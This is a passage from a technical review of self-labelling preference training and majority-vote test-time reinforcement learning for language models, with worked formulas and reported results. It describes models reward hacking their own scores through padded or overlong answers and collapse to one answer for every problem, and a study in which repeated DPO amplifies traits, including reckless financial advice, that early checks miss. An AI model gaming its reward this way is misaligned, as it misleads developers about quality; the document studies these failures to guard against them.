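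A fixed reference also slows learning on pairs that it ranks wrongly. In their paper on reference mismatch, Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1, where the reference gives the loser a log-probability 3 nats higher than the winner's and training has narrowed the gap to 1 nat. The policy still gives the loser the higher probability, but because the gap has shrunk by 2 nats, DPO's weight on the pair has already dropped to 0.12. Even a reference that had already been through preference training ranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs wrongly.

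Yuan and colleagues propose a smaller fix, which treats the reference as neutral on the pairs it ranks wrongly and leaves it unchanged on the rest. Both fixes assume that the label is right. In a self-labelling loop, when the label and the reference disagree, the label may be wrong, and in that case the fading weight limits the damage.

#### Moving the reference or adjusting β

A developer can also loosen the penalty by lowering β. Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, keeps the starting model as the reference and chooses β for each pair by estimating the effect of a slightly lower or higher value. If the lower β would separate winner from loser more clearly and the higher one less clearly, the pair gets the lower β. If the reverse is true, it gets the higher one. Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the baseline for the next step.

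The results below are for 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

| Model and measure | DPO | TR-DPO, soft | TR-DPO, hard | ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% | – |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% | 46.4% |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 37.9% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 44.9% |
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% | 36.7% |

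Updating the reference model raised the base model's score by more than nine points. The Instruct experiment is closer to self-labelling, because the model wrote the answers itself and PairRM, a small public preference model, picked the best and worst of eight. In that experiment, the raw win rate rose by nine points but the length-controlled win rate rose by only about three, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. The change on Arena-Hard was within the margin of error. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO figures from an earlier paper instead of rerunning DPO, so part of each gap may reflect differences in training.

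Their results on Reddit summaries were mixed. With hard updates, a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model won 49.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO and lost 41.0%, while a 12-billion-parameter model won 42.0% and lost 45.6%. Each comparison used 500 posts, so the first gap is at the edge of random error and the second is well within it.

A policy trained with a moving reference may score higher only because it has moved further from the starting model, and not because over-optimisation has fallen. To account for this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues at several values of β and plotted GPT-4's ratings against KL divergence from the starting model. At small distances, DPO and its moving-reference variant, TR-DPO, did equally well. As the distance grew, DPO's ratings fell first, while TR-DPO's reached a later and higher peak. They conclude that lowering β alone cannot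 match a moving reference.

Lee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with Gemma 2 2B on the same collection of dialogues, using PairRM as the judge. Both forms of TR-DPO moved further from the starting model than DPO or ε-DPO did, and neither performed as well as ε-DPO at equal KL. The two studies used different models, judges and baselines, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But ε-DPO beat TR-DPO on two of the three Instruct measures with a fixed reference. Most of the benefit of a moving reference may therefore come from a looser penalty, as the exact algebra suggests, which a well-chosen β can also provide.

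### Adding the starting model to a self-play loop

Tang and colleagues studied a loop that doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total from its starting point. In self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), the latest policy generates five answers to each prompt, and PairRM estimates how often each would beat the policy's typical answer. The update multiplies an answer's probability by exp(η × win probability), where η sets the step size, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

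They ran SPPO for nine rounds on Mistral 7B. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 peaked at 29.2% in the third round and later fell. They then added a loss term that penalises distance from the starting model and compared several ways of measuring that distance. The last column gives the overlap in wording among 16 answers to the same prompt, so a lower figure means more variety.

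| Penalty on distance from the starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Overlap, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| χ² divergence | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| KL(π‖π_0) | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| KL in both directions | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 0.714 |

The model scored 17.1% before training. Scores were higher with the ordinary KL penalty than without it in every round, and by the third round the difference was nearly six points. Adding the reverse divergence, KL(π_0‖π), lowered the score somewhat in the first round but raised it slightly further by the third. Tang and colleagues chose the combination to raise the score on this benchmark, so part of these gains comes from selection. The best penalty for each model added about five points on Llama 3 8B but only 1.3 on Gemma 2 2B.

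The χ² penalty has the strongest theoretical support, from the coverage bound of Huang and colleagues, but it helped least here. That bound limits how bad the worst case can be, so the penalty it supports need not give the highest average score.

Tang and colleagues attribute the benefit of the penalty to its limiting the effect of errors in PairRM, which has only 0.4 billion parameters. In support of this, the penalised loop with PairRM did about as well on Llama 3 as the unpenalised loop with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, so the penalty can partly make up for a weak preference model. It might also help a model that grades its own answers poorly.

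But answers became longer as the penalty's weight increased, even though the starting model's answers were the shortest of all, so the penalty did not simply keep the policy close to the starting model. The main results do not include the KL divergence from the starting model, so we can't tell from them how much closer to it the penalised policies stayed.

### A mixed reference over many rounds

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* combines the two references explicitly. The paper argues that PPO's separate restraints, one towards the starting model and one towards the latest policy, confine training to the overlap between two regions, which shrinks as the latest policy moves away from the start. It replaces the two restraints with one penalty,

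β[α KL(π‖π_0) + (1−α) KL(π‖π_t)].

Apart from a constant, the weighted sum of logarithms in this penalty equals a single KL divergence from the distribution proportional to π_0^α π_t^(1−α). The optimum is therefore π_0^α π_t^(1−α) exp(A/β), as already quoted. The idealised version of the loop that Tang and colleagues propose has an optimum of the same form when its penalty is a KL divergence. In that case α = τ/(1+τ), where τ is the weight on distance from the starting model and the weight on distance from the latest policy is 1.

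In the main experiments, Qwen2 7B was trained on scores from a 72-billion-parameter model of the same family, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its answers with the starting model's. The best checkpoint trained with the mixed reference won 93% of comparisons on helpfulness, against 88% for the best reinforcement-learning method with a fixed reference. On summaries, the figures were 98% and 83%, but training with the mixed reference did no better on harmlessness.

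Lowering α raised performance and made answers longer. At α = 0, where only the latest policy restrains the update, the answers became needlessly long and 8% of them never reached an end marker. The paper identifies this as reward hacking. The main experiments used α = 0.1.

The paper also plots reward against KL, but the plot does not show that the mixed reference achieves more reward at a given distance from the starting model. Although the mixed reference looks more efficient than its rivals, the KL plotted for it is the mixed penalty instead of that distance. At α = 0.1, if the latest step is small, the mixed penalty is only about a tenth of the distance.

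#### What α does

For a fixed reward, the earlier rule for the coefficient on A/β gives, after t exact rounds,

c = (1 − (1−α)^t)/α.

The table applies this formula to the version of the three-response example in which the model's reward wrongly ranks C first. The gold reward starts at 0.34.

| α | c after 5 rounds | c after 10 rounds | Limit of c | Gold reward at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
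| 1 (fixed reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 1/2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 1/3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 1/10 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 10 | 0.26 |
| 0 (moving reference) | 5 | 10 | None | 0.20 |

Any α above about 0.15 leaves this model better than it started, no matter how many rounds follow. At α = 0.1, the gold reward rises for about three rounds, then falls back to its starting value by the tenth. A small α therefore looks much like a moving reference for the first few rounds, so a short experiment would not show whether the eventual limit is safe.

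The policy settles at an effective penalty of αβ, so the penalty's strength depends on both coefficients. The paper's main experiments used α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, for an effective penalty of 0.005. Another experiment, with a reward model trained on human preferences, used 0.5 for both, for an effective penalty of 0.25, which is fifty times as strong even though β is only ten times as large.

#### When the reward comes from the policy

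The limit on c can disappear when the policy supplies its own reward. Suppose A is the latest policy's implicit reward measured against the starting model, β log(π_t/π_0). This reward has already grown by a factor of c, so the next round gives

c ← (1−α)c + c = (2−α)c.

With equal weights on the two references, c rises from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4. It grows without limit for any α below 1, so a mixed reference only slows the growth in this loop. Measuring the implicit reward against the mixture used in the previous round restores the limit of 1/α.

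With the latest policy's log-probability as the reward, the policy is a power of the starting model, and the exponent follows

a ← α + (1 − α + 1/β)a.

It settles only if β exceeds 1/α. At α = 0.1, β would have to exceed 10, compared with 1 for a fixed reference.

The paper also rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. This would stop the geometric growth of an implicit reward, because doubling every score would no longer change the update. The protection weakens if the policy starts to collapse, because rescaling then magnifies the small differences that remain between its answers. These results for self-made rewards follow from substituting the reward into the paper's formula, but the paper doesn't include them.

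### Continuing or restarting

Roe and colleagues asked whether a tendency grows when a model trains repeatedly on its own outputs. They gave each model one of seven traits and ran the DPO experiments with four of them: superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone, cynicism about human nature, and misalignment in the form of reckless financial advice. GPT-4o-mini scored from 1 to 100 how strongly the models' answers to 12 everyday questions, such as how to prepare for a job interview, showed the trait.

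The DPO runs used Qwen3 4B. In the first cycle, 100 answers showing the trait were the winners, and the initial model's answers to the same prompts were the losers. In every later cycle, the latest model wrote the winners and the initial model wrote the losers. The researchers varied the number of pairs per cycle from 40 to 160 and β from 0.025 to 0.4.

When each cycle continued from the previous cycle's weights, superstitious optimism grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, including those with the largest β. The effusive tone grew strongly, cynicism grew moderately and misalignment grew very little. Some runs ended with the trait at its extreme.

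After the first cycle, the trait scores were still close to the initial model's. They grew in later cycles, from a difference that had barely shown up in the answers to the 12 questions. A developer who tested for a trait only after the first cycle could therefore miss one that later cycles would amplify.

When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs in each cycle, but its scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Raising the learning rate further mostly made the restarted models incoherent.

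#### Why restarting worked

Nothing in this set-up computes an implicit reward, because the newer model's answer wins by construction. Roe and colleagues intended it to represent users who consistently prefer the latest model. Even so, the labels are closer to an implicit reward than they look. Take two answers, a and b, that either model could have written. The odds that a is the winner and b the loser, and not the other way round, are

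π_t(a)π_0(b) / (π_t(b)π_0(a)).

The logarithm of these odds is the difference between the two answers in log(π_t/π_0). With enough pairs, the data therefore match soft Bradley–Terry labels from the latest policy's implicit reward, measured against the initial model with a coefficient of 1. The exact optimum of the next cycle is

π_(t+1) ∝ π_ref (π_t/π_0)^(1/β).

Under exact optimisation with β = 0.1, each cycle would multiply the exponent on the original change by 11 if training continues, and by 10 if it restarts with the initial model as the reference. Growth would be rapid in both cases, but rapid growth did not occur.

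The most likely reason is that each cycle stopped far short of its optimum. A cycle makes only 40 small updates, because it goes through 80 pairs once, two per step. However strongly its data favour the trait, a restarted model can move only as far from the initial model as 40 updates allow, whereas a continued model adds 40 more each cycle. The exception among the restarted runs fits this explanation, since it had more updates and larger steps. Roe and colleagues do not make this argument, but it suggests that the short training limited the restarted models more than the KL penalty did.

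Like the study by Wolf and colleagues, this experiment cannot separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the reference model. A third set of runs, continuing from the latest weights with the initial model as the reference, would separate the two effects. The collapse of the plain loop in the CREAM experiments suggests that a fixed reference alone would not be enough to prevent collapse.

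The source of the rejected answers mattered less. Roe and colleagues repeated the continued runs with rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model, and superstitious optimism still grew reliably. DPO can strengthen a trait as long as the rejected answers show slightly less of it than the chosen ones.

#### Imitation does not build up in the same way

By contrast, the traits mostly persisted or faded under supervised fine-tuning, where each new model learned to imitate the previous model's answers, usually starting from the initial weights. This continued for 20 cycles in some runs. Larger training sets preserved the traits without strengthening them.

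A few runs did show growth, but it was hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism rose with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 generated examples per cycle, but faded almost to zero with 26 seed examples. When Roe and colleagues reran the cases that had grown, using the same seeded models and new random seeds, 25% grew again. When they also retrained the seeded models, 1 run in 170 grew. Training on free-form documents instead of chat answers produced growth in 12 of 270 runs.

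Perfect imitation reproduces the previous model, so it does not push a trait further. DPO trains on the difference between two models and can extend that difference each time. This contrast between the methods remained when training continued from the latest weights. Supervised training on documents showed no clear growth even without restarts, and growth in a hopeless tone was similarly erratic with or without them. The steady growth in the DPO runs therefore required both a preference for the newer model and weights that carried over between rounds.

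#### Coherence fell late and unevenly

Roe and colleagues suggest that losing coherence partly protects against runaway traits, because an incoherent model is easy to notice. This held best for supervised fine-tuning, where one model's lucky optimism eventually turned into strings of emojis. In most of the continued DPO runs, the coherence score stayed high. Sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle, and some answers turned into chains of brief reassurances, but the judge penalised this only slightly.

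The researchers also estimated how many plausible next words the model had at each point in an answer. For superstitious optimism, this number rose along with the trait, so the trait's growth was not simply a collapse onto a few phrases. The number fell sharply in three runs, all with small β and 120 or 160 pairs per cycle, and so did coherence. At moderate settings, then, a developer could not have detected the trait's growth by checking for incoherence or a loss of variety.

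### What each anchor costs

Gorbatovski and colleagues improved on ordinary DPO by letting the reference model change during training, and Tang and colleagues improved on SPPO by keeping the policy closer to the starting model. These findings are compatible because the baselines had opposite faults. DPO made one pass over fixed data under a penalty that was probably too strong, while SPPO ran for up to nine rounds with no limit on how far the policy could drift from the starting model overall.

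In the Llama 3 experiments, using a fixed reference with a single β lowered length-controlled win rate by three to nine points. Most of that loss seems avoidable, since ε-DPO kept the reference fixed and still recovered more points than the Instruct model had lost. A remaining drawback is that the model learns slowly from pairs the reference ranks wrongly, which is harmful if the labels are good but a useful safeguard if they are bad.

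A moving reference does little harm at first, which makes it attractive in experiments of one or two rounds. By the third round, SPPO on Mistral 7B scored nearly six points lower with a moving reference than the same loop did with a KL penalty. A mixed reference can avoid these losses if α is right, but finding the right α, like finding the right β, requires an outside measure of quality.

The drawbacks of restarting are the least certain, because Roe and colleagues measured unwanted traits but not useful skills. If short training held the traits back, it would hold back improvements as well. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies did improve from round to round, but they had new gold labels each time. A self-labelling model that restarts can improve on its first round only if its labels get better or each round trains for longer, and longer training also gives unwanted traits more time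 to grow.

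## Training on majority votes and confidence

When researchers train a model on majority votes for mathematics problems, they can keep the correct answers out of training and use them only for measurement. This lets them track the proxy reward (agreement) and the gold reward (correctness) through the same run. They can then check whether the model's own score is still rising when quality falls, which the main results for the self-labelled loops do not show.

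### The majority-vote update

In majority-vote training, a response gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the model's most common final answer, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this answer the majority even when fewer than half of the responses reach it.

Let p be the total probability that the policy gives to responses with the majority answer. By the exact solution given earlier, one full step multiplies the probability of each such response by e^(1/β), then rescales. The new share is

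p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

so the odds p/(1−p) grow by a factor of e^(1/β). With a moving reference, every step applies this factor again. With a fixed reference and an unchanged majority, the second step has the same reward and the same reference as the first, so the gain happens once. If p starts at 0.4 and β is 1, a fixed reference takes it to 0.64 and holds it there. A moving reference takes it to 0.83 after two steps and 0.99 after five.

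A fixed reference helps much less at the values of β that people use. Raising the majority answer's probability from 40% to 100% requires a KL divergence of only log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, because the policy can keep the relative probabilities of all the responses that reach that answer. This increases the average reward by 0.6, and at β = 0.001, a common setting, the KL penalty subtracts less than 0.001. To keep the majority answer below 90% in this example, β would have to be at least 0.38.

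He and colleagues prove that p converges to 1 when the current policy serves as the reference at each step. They assume the majority answer never changes and every update makes progress. The proof also requires each update to cover at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the exact optimum, because otherwise p could keep rising but level off at, say, 0.5. Once p is close to 1, each update multiplies the gap between p and 1 by about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). The rate in the theorem, e^(−1/β), is faster but holds only when each update reaches the optimum. At β = 1, such updates multiply the gap by 0.37, while updates that cover 1% of the distance multiply it by 0.994.

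In a check on four single problems, with 1,024 responses per step, the majority answer never changed, and its share of the responses rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% in 50 steps.

Convergence does not show whether the answer is right, and drawing more samples does not help with that. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. The sampled vote may differ from the policy's most probable answer, or that answer may be wrong. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model reaches the correct one 60% of the time. A vote among 15 responses is right 79% of the time, and a vote among 63 is right about 95% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the vote among 15 is wrong 79% of the time and the vote among 63 is wrong about 95% of the time.

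### Early gains

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. They sampled 64 responses per question for the majority vote and trained on 32 of them. The table gives average accuracy before and after training for four of their models. AIME and AMC are school mathematics contests, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

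| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

These gains are far larger than any from self-labelled preference pairs on questions with known answers. Training on one benchmark also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others, so the model did more than make its answers to the training questions more consistent.

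The theorem covers one problem in isolation. If every problem converged to its initial majority answer, final accuracy would equal the share of problems on which the starting model's vote was right. Zuo and colleagues found that training raised accuracy above this level, and that the accuracy of the vote also rose during training. Some votes must therefore have changed from wrong to right. This can happen if training on one problem changes the answers to another, an effect that can also do harm.

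### Accuracy falls while agreement rises

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of loop for longer and on more problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on contests that were not in the training data. On two of the collections, the self-rewarded model roughly matched one trained with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the two models' accuracy was similar at first. The self-rewarded model's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the other model continued to improve slowly.

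When the model collapsed, its self-generated reward and its average KL divergence per token from the starting model both jumped. Its responses had become strings of almost random words followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. The model had over-optimised its own reward despite a KL penalty with β = 0.001.

Shafayat and colleagues explain that a policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns the maximum reward, since all its responses agree. But a policy that always gives each problem its original majority answer also earns the maximum, and normally has a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. The second policy would then score higher under any positive KL penalty, so exact optimisation would not produce the collapse to a single answer. The collapse must come from how the network reaches high agreement, and a rule that ignores the problem may be easier for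 it to learn.

Three changes to the procedure helped:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so 1% of the DAPO problems, held out with their answers, was enough to find the peak.
- **Easier problems.** Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the starting model's votes were most lopsided, which requires no correct answers. The model then trained for three passes without collapsing.
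- **Frozen labels.** They took the votes once, from the starting model, and trained against those. Training became much more stable and accuracy was comparable.

An earlier section left open whether a judge that updates with the policy does better than a frozen one. For majority votes in this experiment, updating the labels brought no clear benefit over freezing them and made training less stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly reports less collapse after separating the reward from the current policy.

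Fixing the labels is not enough to prevent collapse if the responses are fixed too. In an extreme test, He and colleagues sampled one set of responses to 1,024 problems, rewarded them using the initial majority vote, and made 1,024 updates on that set. The proxy reward reached 1, and accuracy on all three test contests fell to zero. Shafayat and colleagues' model instead kept generating new responses, which were scored against the old labels. DPO on a fixed batch of self-labelled pairs is closer to the extreme test, though it usually involves far fewer updates.

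### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues compared majority voting with four confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without preference training. The first two rewards were the probability of the whole response and the average log-probability of its tokens. The third rewarded low entropy in the next-token distributions, meaning little spread among possible next tokens. The fourth, self-certainty, rewarded next-token distributions far from uniform.

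Training on DAPO typically raised accuracy at first and later lowered it, but the rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy declined gradually with majority voting and self-certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but a model can raise the average by repeating predictable text. Both the average log-probability and the entropy reward led to padding. The earlier calculation, which suggested that averaging would slow sharpening considerably, did not account for padding because it held response length fixed.

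He and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses per problem, the number of updates per batch of responses, and the KL penalty. Nearly every change affected only when the model collapsed. Even when they combined the settings that had delayed collapse the most, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that the pattern is probably a fundamental limit. However, when they trained on self-certainty, the model neither collapsed nor improved much in several settings.

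The model collapsed sooner when it was trained with more responses per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 responses and within 220 with 16, but lasted a full pass with 8 or fewer. This fits the analysis by Wang and colleagues, in which extra samples make the vote more decisive without making the favoured answer more likely to be correct.

The default runs had no KL penalty. Adding one with β = 0.005 delayed collapse under majority voting by about 40 steps and made training more erratic. He and colleagues attribute this to competition between the reward and the penalty. The exact update suggests a simpler reason: the penalty was far too weak. At β = 0.005, even a fixed reference allows the odds of the majority answer to grow by a factor of e^200. The experiment shows that a weak penalty does not prevent collapse, but not whether a stronger one, with β near 0.4, would. A penalty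 that strong would probably also hold back much of the early improvement.

Some models collapsed much sooner than others. Under majority voting, a Llama 3.1 8B base model collapsed by step 40 and a Qwen2.5 1.5B base model by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size that had learned from a stronger model's reasoning stayed accurate throughout. In both comparisons within a model family, the larger model collapsed sooner (4 billion parameters against 1.7 billion, and 8 billion against 3 billion). Zuo and colleagues had found that larger models reached higher accuracy, but the two findings are compatible because they trained on small benchmarks, where collapse is rare.

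He et al. propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training with correct answers, and this predicted the gain well across seven models. They say the test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which the self-assigned rewards match the true rewards less than 1% of the time, and finding that step requires correct answers.

### A few problems or many

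He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, the model grew more confident and its greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Training on one problem could still correct another. The researchers picked six problems on which the model's most confident response was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. Every run corrected two problems that the model had not practised. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model was trained on them directly, so its most confident responses to them were already mostly correct. A general increase in confidence would be enough to make the model give those answers.

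The number of problems made the largest difference. When He and colleagues trained on subsets of DAPO for 600 steps each, the model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds. Even training on 32 problems chosen because the starting model's vote was wrong did no visible damage. Almost all the labels in that run were wrong, yet accuracy on two other contests rose. Part of the early gain in these experiments must therefore come from something other than correct labels. One possibility, which they take from earlier work, is that the model learns to present its answer in the expected format.

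Their explanation is that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the KL divergence was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. These figures are probably averages per token, because their formula covers whole responses and gives 0.92 nats for moving from a 40% majority to near-unanimity. Either way, the KL divergence was only about twice as high in the run that collapsed as in the stable one, so a limit based on KL alone would leave little room for error.

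#### Why the number matters

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism. In Ding's model, each of N problems has two possible answers, and problem i has a logit

z_i = u_i + λv.

A positive logit favours the first answer and a negative one the second. The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects every problem, as a general preference for short answers or for one particular number would. The constant λ measures how strongly v acts.

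When three responses vote, the average push on a logit is F = p(1−p)(2p−1), where p is the probability of the first answer. The push is always towards the answer that the model already favours. With learning rate η, the logit changes at the rate

(η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ² × (the average of F over all problems).

The first term raises the model's confidence in each separate answer. It shrinks as N grows, because each problem supplies only 1/N of the training signal. The second term does not shrink, because every problem contributes to the update to v.

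If half of the problems favour each answer, the shared pushes cancel. Random sampling soon upsets the balance slightly. While the model is undecided, with a probability below about 79% for its favoured answer, a small common shift produces a larger common push, and the imbalance grows. Once the model is surer than that, the imbalance shrinks. The outcome depends on whether the individual answers become firm before the shared shift overturns half of them. With more problems they take longer to become firm. The critical number is roughly

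N_c = log(1/δ) / (λ² log[F\*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, a is the initial size of the logits, and F\* is the largest value of F, about 0.096.

In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62% for each favoured answer, the threshold was about 540 problems. With more problems than that, agreement rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%. Halving λ roughly quadruples the threshold. Increasing the starting probability to 75% raised the threshold to 8,740 problems, which may be why the easier part of DAPO was safer. The 540 figure is close to He and colleagues' range only by coincidence, because Ding chose λ for the simulations and did not measure it in a pretrained language model.

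Ding tested a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, on deciding which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. A version whose design ruled out the shared shift never collapsed, and adding the shift back caused collapse. This is good evidence that the shift causes collapse in that network. Predictions based on measurements before training ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but they underestimated how often collapse would occur and were right no more often than always predicting collapse. In one setting with an expected risk near zero, 17 of 42 runs collapsed.

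Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across the batch. The network no longer gave every prompt the same answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another rule unrelated to the task. A developer who checked only that answers varied across prompts would have missed this failure. The theory does not include a KL penalty, so it does not predict how strong the penalty would have to be to keep the shared parameter from drifting.

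### How much exploration prevents collapse

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, ignore the coupling between problems and study what keeps a policy producing several answers to a single problem. They define exploration as any term that keeps the policy spread over many answers. If its strength is below a lower threshold, only policies that have settled on one answer are stable. Above an upper threshold, only spread-out policies are stable. Between the two, the result depends on where training starts.

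One of their examples is a bonus for rare answers. In a group of G responses, an answer that appears k times earns an extra c log(G/k). Suppose the policy has nearly collapsed, so that G−1 responses agree and one differs. The odd response earns c log G, and each of the others earns 1 + c log(G/(G−1)). The odd one comes out ahead when

c > 1/log(G−1),

which is 0.51 for groups of eight.

How strong the bonus must be also depends on where it is added. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in most of these experiments, divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Near collapse the standard deviation is small, so the division enlarges the reward for agreeing. It does not enlarge a bonus added afterwards, which must therefore be about three times as strong as one added before, with a strength of 1.55 for groups of eight. GRPO also adds its KL penalty after the division,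 so the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward as the policy concentrates.

Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the starting model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had settled on one answer in 66–79% of the problems they could assess. This share was at most 2% when a bonus with c = 0.6 was added before the division, and 62–77% when the same bonus was added after it.

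In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of a single response, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct response out of 32. For the last row, a separate reward model chose the best of 32 responses.

| | Before training | Majority voting | Majority voting with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Pass@32 | – | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

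With the bonus, more problems still had a correct answer among the sampled responses, but nearly all of the gain in single-response accuracy was lost. On these problems, the bonus prevented collapse mostly by keeping the model close to its starting point. The untrained model did better than either trained one, even when a separate model chose among the responses.

Hwang and Hwang prove that a bonus of this kind, if it treats all answers alike, never changes their ranking on a single problem, so a wrong answer that starts in first place stays there unless other information overturns it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes each round until an outside tool checks it. Such a correction works only if the right answer appears among the samples. To allow intervention before the right answer disappears, *Detecting and Mitigating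 the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is on each problem and how often the label changes.

Hwang and Hwang treat a KL penalty as only partly a form of exploration, because it pulls the model towards the reference model's preferences and not towards an even spread of answers. They estimate that TTRL's coefficient of 0.001 is far too small to prevent collapse. Their thresholds cover only a single problem with one leading answer, and they approximate the effect of GRPO's division. The free-form experiment used a single family of models and no KL penalty. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the answers to most questions settled on the same letter, an effect of shared parameters that their theory omits.

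### What carries over to preference pairs

He and colleagues exclude from their analysis the kind of open-ended self-rewarding that Yuan and colleagues introduced, and there are good reasons not to apply their theorem to it directly. Majority voting rewards an answer for being common, whereas a model prompted to grade scores each response separately and may give a rare one the highest mark, so training does not automatically increase the model's existing confidence. Essays also have no final answer to count. Voting works in mathematics partly because correct solutions reach the same answer while mistakes often lead to different ones, and nothing similar guarantees that the best essay resembles the others.

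Wang and colleagues connect the two settings by turning votes into pairs. A response with the majority answer becomes the winner and one with another answer becomes the loser. DPO then trains on these pairs, with the previous policy as the reference. The update derived above does not describe this procedure exactly, because the labels are hard and the DPO loss therefore keeps pushing winner and loser apart at any β, as shown earlier. Their method gives less weight to pairs from closely divided votes, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons. They acknowledge that it cannot detect when a decisive majority is wrong. A preference loop that relies on its judge's most confident rankings would have the same weakness.

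Voting also produces no pair when all responses to a problem agree, because there is no losing response. GRPO similarly gives no update for a unanimous group. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that this is why training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 stabilised without collapsing. Open-ended pairs lack this safeguard. DICE, for example, always pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, even when they barely differ. Repeating a small set of open-ended prompts may therefore be less safe than the mathematics results suggest, and DICE's performance did fall in its third round on the same prompts.

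Ding's mechanism could partly apply to self-labelled preference training. A judge's bias towards length, headings or a confident tone affects nearly every prompt, so each pair would push the same shared parameters in the same direction. In Ding's model, the shared shift has to grow from random noise because the problems start in balance. A consistent bias in a judge would push the parameters from the first step, so using a small number of prompts might do little to prevent the shift. No experiment has tested this by varying the number of prompts in a self-labelled preference loop.

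He and colleagues ran the closest test of a prompted judge, using Countdown puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model graded its own solutions with a checking prompt, and the researchers compared the grades with the true results. The grades became less accurate around step 200, as the policy began to exploit them, and then recovered, while true performance kept rising. An instruction-trained Qwen3 1.7B went from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base model of the same size succeeded with one wording of the prompt and failed with the other. This loop probably kept working because checking a sum is much easier than finding it, whereas grading an essay may be no easier than writing one.

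## What developers report about self-judgement in production training

Most of the experiments so far used small models and changed one thing at a time. Companies that train large models for release combine self-judgement with several other signals and publish less detail. Their papers show where they rely on a model's own judgement and what safeguards they add.

### Constitutional AI and the first AI preference labels

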